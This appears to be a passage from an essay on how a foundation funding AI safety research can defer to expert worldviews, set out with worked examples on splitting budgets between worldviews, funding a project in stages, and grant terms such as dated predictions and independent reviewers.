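Suppose a foundation has $10 million. One worldview holds that only new theory can make AI safe, and values theory at 10 units per million dollars and experiments at 1. Its rival values experiments at 4 and theory at nothing. If the foundation gives the first worldview 20% of its trust, the averages are

theory: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.0

experiments: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4

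On these figures, all $10 million should go to experiments. If the foundation's trust in the first worldview rises above 31%, all the money should go to theory. Under Ngo's proposal, theory gets $2 million at 20% trust and $3.1 million at 31%. Judged by the averages, the foundation loses 2.8 units out of 34, or about 8%, by giving theory $2 million.

In return, Ngo's proposal protects the foundation from exaggeration, which matters when nobody can check a theorist's figures. A theorist who says that her work is worth 100 units instead of 10 would get the whole budget under averaging, but she still gets 20% under Ngo's proposal. The proposal also makes it less important whether she should be 60% or 90% confident, because she would probably spend the money on the same project either way. Ngo therefore thinks funders should care less about whether an expert's probabilities are well calibrated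 than about whether her predictions were original and roughly right.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this with Ngo in the discussion of Garfinkel's post on Yudkowsky's record. He agreed that dividing resources was a reasonable way to defer, but said the amount of trust still mattered, because a worldview whose share rises from 10% to 20% has twice as much to spend. Ngo answered that there are so many possible actions that each worldview's influence can be concentrated on its top priorities, with concessions elsewhere. Shah replied that money and staff are priorities for every worldview, and bargaining doesn't create more of either. Shah seems right in the case of a foundation with a fixed budget.

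They also disagreed about how to set the shares. Ngo would ideally base them on how well an expert's past advice would have worked. Shah agreed that this would be the best guide if anyone could measure it, but thought it much harder to judge than the accuracy of the expert's past beliefs. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky's influence is hard to assess. Yudkowsky brought people into alignment research early, but he also put off some machine-learning researchers, and others might have raised the same concerns without him.

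A commenter on Ngo's post objected that worldviews rarely cover everything. One may lead to a firm prediction about a subject the other doesn't cover, and a funder can then use both without dividing anything between them. This works for some questions about facts, but it doesn't help when the worldviews differ in what they treat as valuable. Open Philanthropy has faced this problem in choosing between causes, for instance when deciding how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a person's.

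A foundation might reasonably use shares to decide how much to spend on each broad approach, and use estimates of cost and value to choose projects within each one.

### Paying for a first stage

A foundation can often avoid relying so heavily on the researcher's confidence by paying for a small part of the project first. Suppose her project would cost $3 million, has a 10% chance of success and would be worth $20 million. If the foundation pays at once, its average result is

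0.1 × $20 million − $3 million = −$1 million

Now suppose that a first stage costs $0.5 million of the total. Call a project sound if it would succeed with full funding. 80% of sound projects pass the first stage, and so do 20% of unsound ones. The chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and only then does the foundation pay the other $2.5 million. In 8% of cases the project passes and is sound. The average result is

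0.08 × $20 million − $0.5 million − 0.26 × $2.5 million = $0.45 million

A project that passes has a 31% chance of success, so the foundation should give it the rest of the money. One that fails has a chance of less than 3%, so the foundation should stop funding it.

The gain depends on the first stage being a real test. If more than 40% of unsound projects pass it, the foundation loses money. The foundation also has to be willing to stop funding projects that fail. If it relents on half of them, it loses about $0.28 million on average. Relenting is tempting when the researcher is confident and can truthfully say that good projects sometimes fail their first test.

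The foundation doesn't need a precise estimate of her chances. With these costs, paying in stages gains money on average if the chance of success is above about 7%, and is better than paying at once if the chance is below about 36%. Suppose the foundation would give a project like this a 3% chance if anyone else proposed it, and thinks the researcher's confidence multiplies the odds by 4. Its estimate is then 11%, so the first stage is worth funding. At 3%, paying in stages would lose about $0.57 million on average, so the foundation would be funding even the first stage only because it defers to her.

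Some research has no useful first stage. A theory may look equally unpromising for ten years whether or not it is about to succeed, and demanding early results would push researchers towards whatever produces them. A foundation can still limit its losses by paying one person's salary instead of a whole team's.

### Terms to write into the grant

In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, a staff member (2025) wrote that the institute wanted to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". A foundation can agree to that and still ask for evidence that doesn't require anyone to explain an intuition.

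Before it pays, the foundation can ask the researcher for dated predictions with probabilities and agree with her on who will score them. The predictions should be ones that would probably come out differently if she were wrong. A suitable one would be "By June 2028 the method will work on a model ten times larger, 80%", because a sceptic might say 15%. MIRI's forecast that reviewers would be unimpressed doesn't meet this standard. If the scores will decide whether she gets the second payment, the foundation should also have someone else predict the same outcomes, so that she can't pass by choosing easy ones.

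The foundation should choose an independent reviewer itself and get a written probability before anyone tells the reviewer about the researcher's confidence or the other funders. MIRI complained, fairly, that reviewers had too little time, and a foundation about to spend $3 million can afford to pay someone for a month. If the work is secret, the reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement. The foundation should also record how many reviewers it asked, including those whose answers it didn't like.

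Finally, the staff should write down whose judgment the grant rests on. The note could read: "We would give this 3% from anyone else. We give it 11% because of her record on similar projects, though we have not been able to check her reasons. We will stop in June 2028 if the first stage fails." Anyone who reviews the grant later can tell whether the foundation misjudged the project or the person. The note would also help other donors, who Open Philanthropy found sometimes believed it had investigated organizations more deeply than it had. A donor who reads that the 11% came from trusting one researcher won't mistake the grant for a second opinion.
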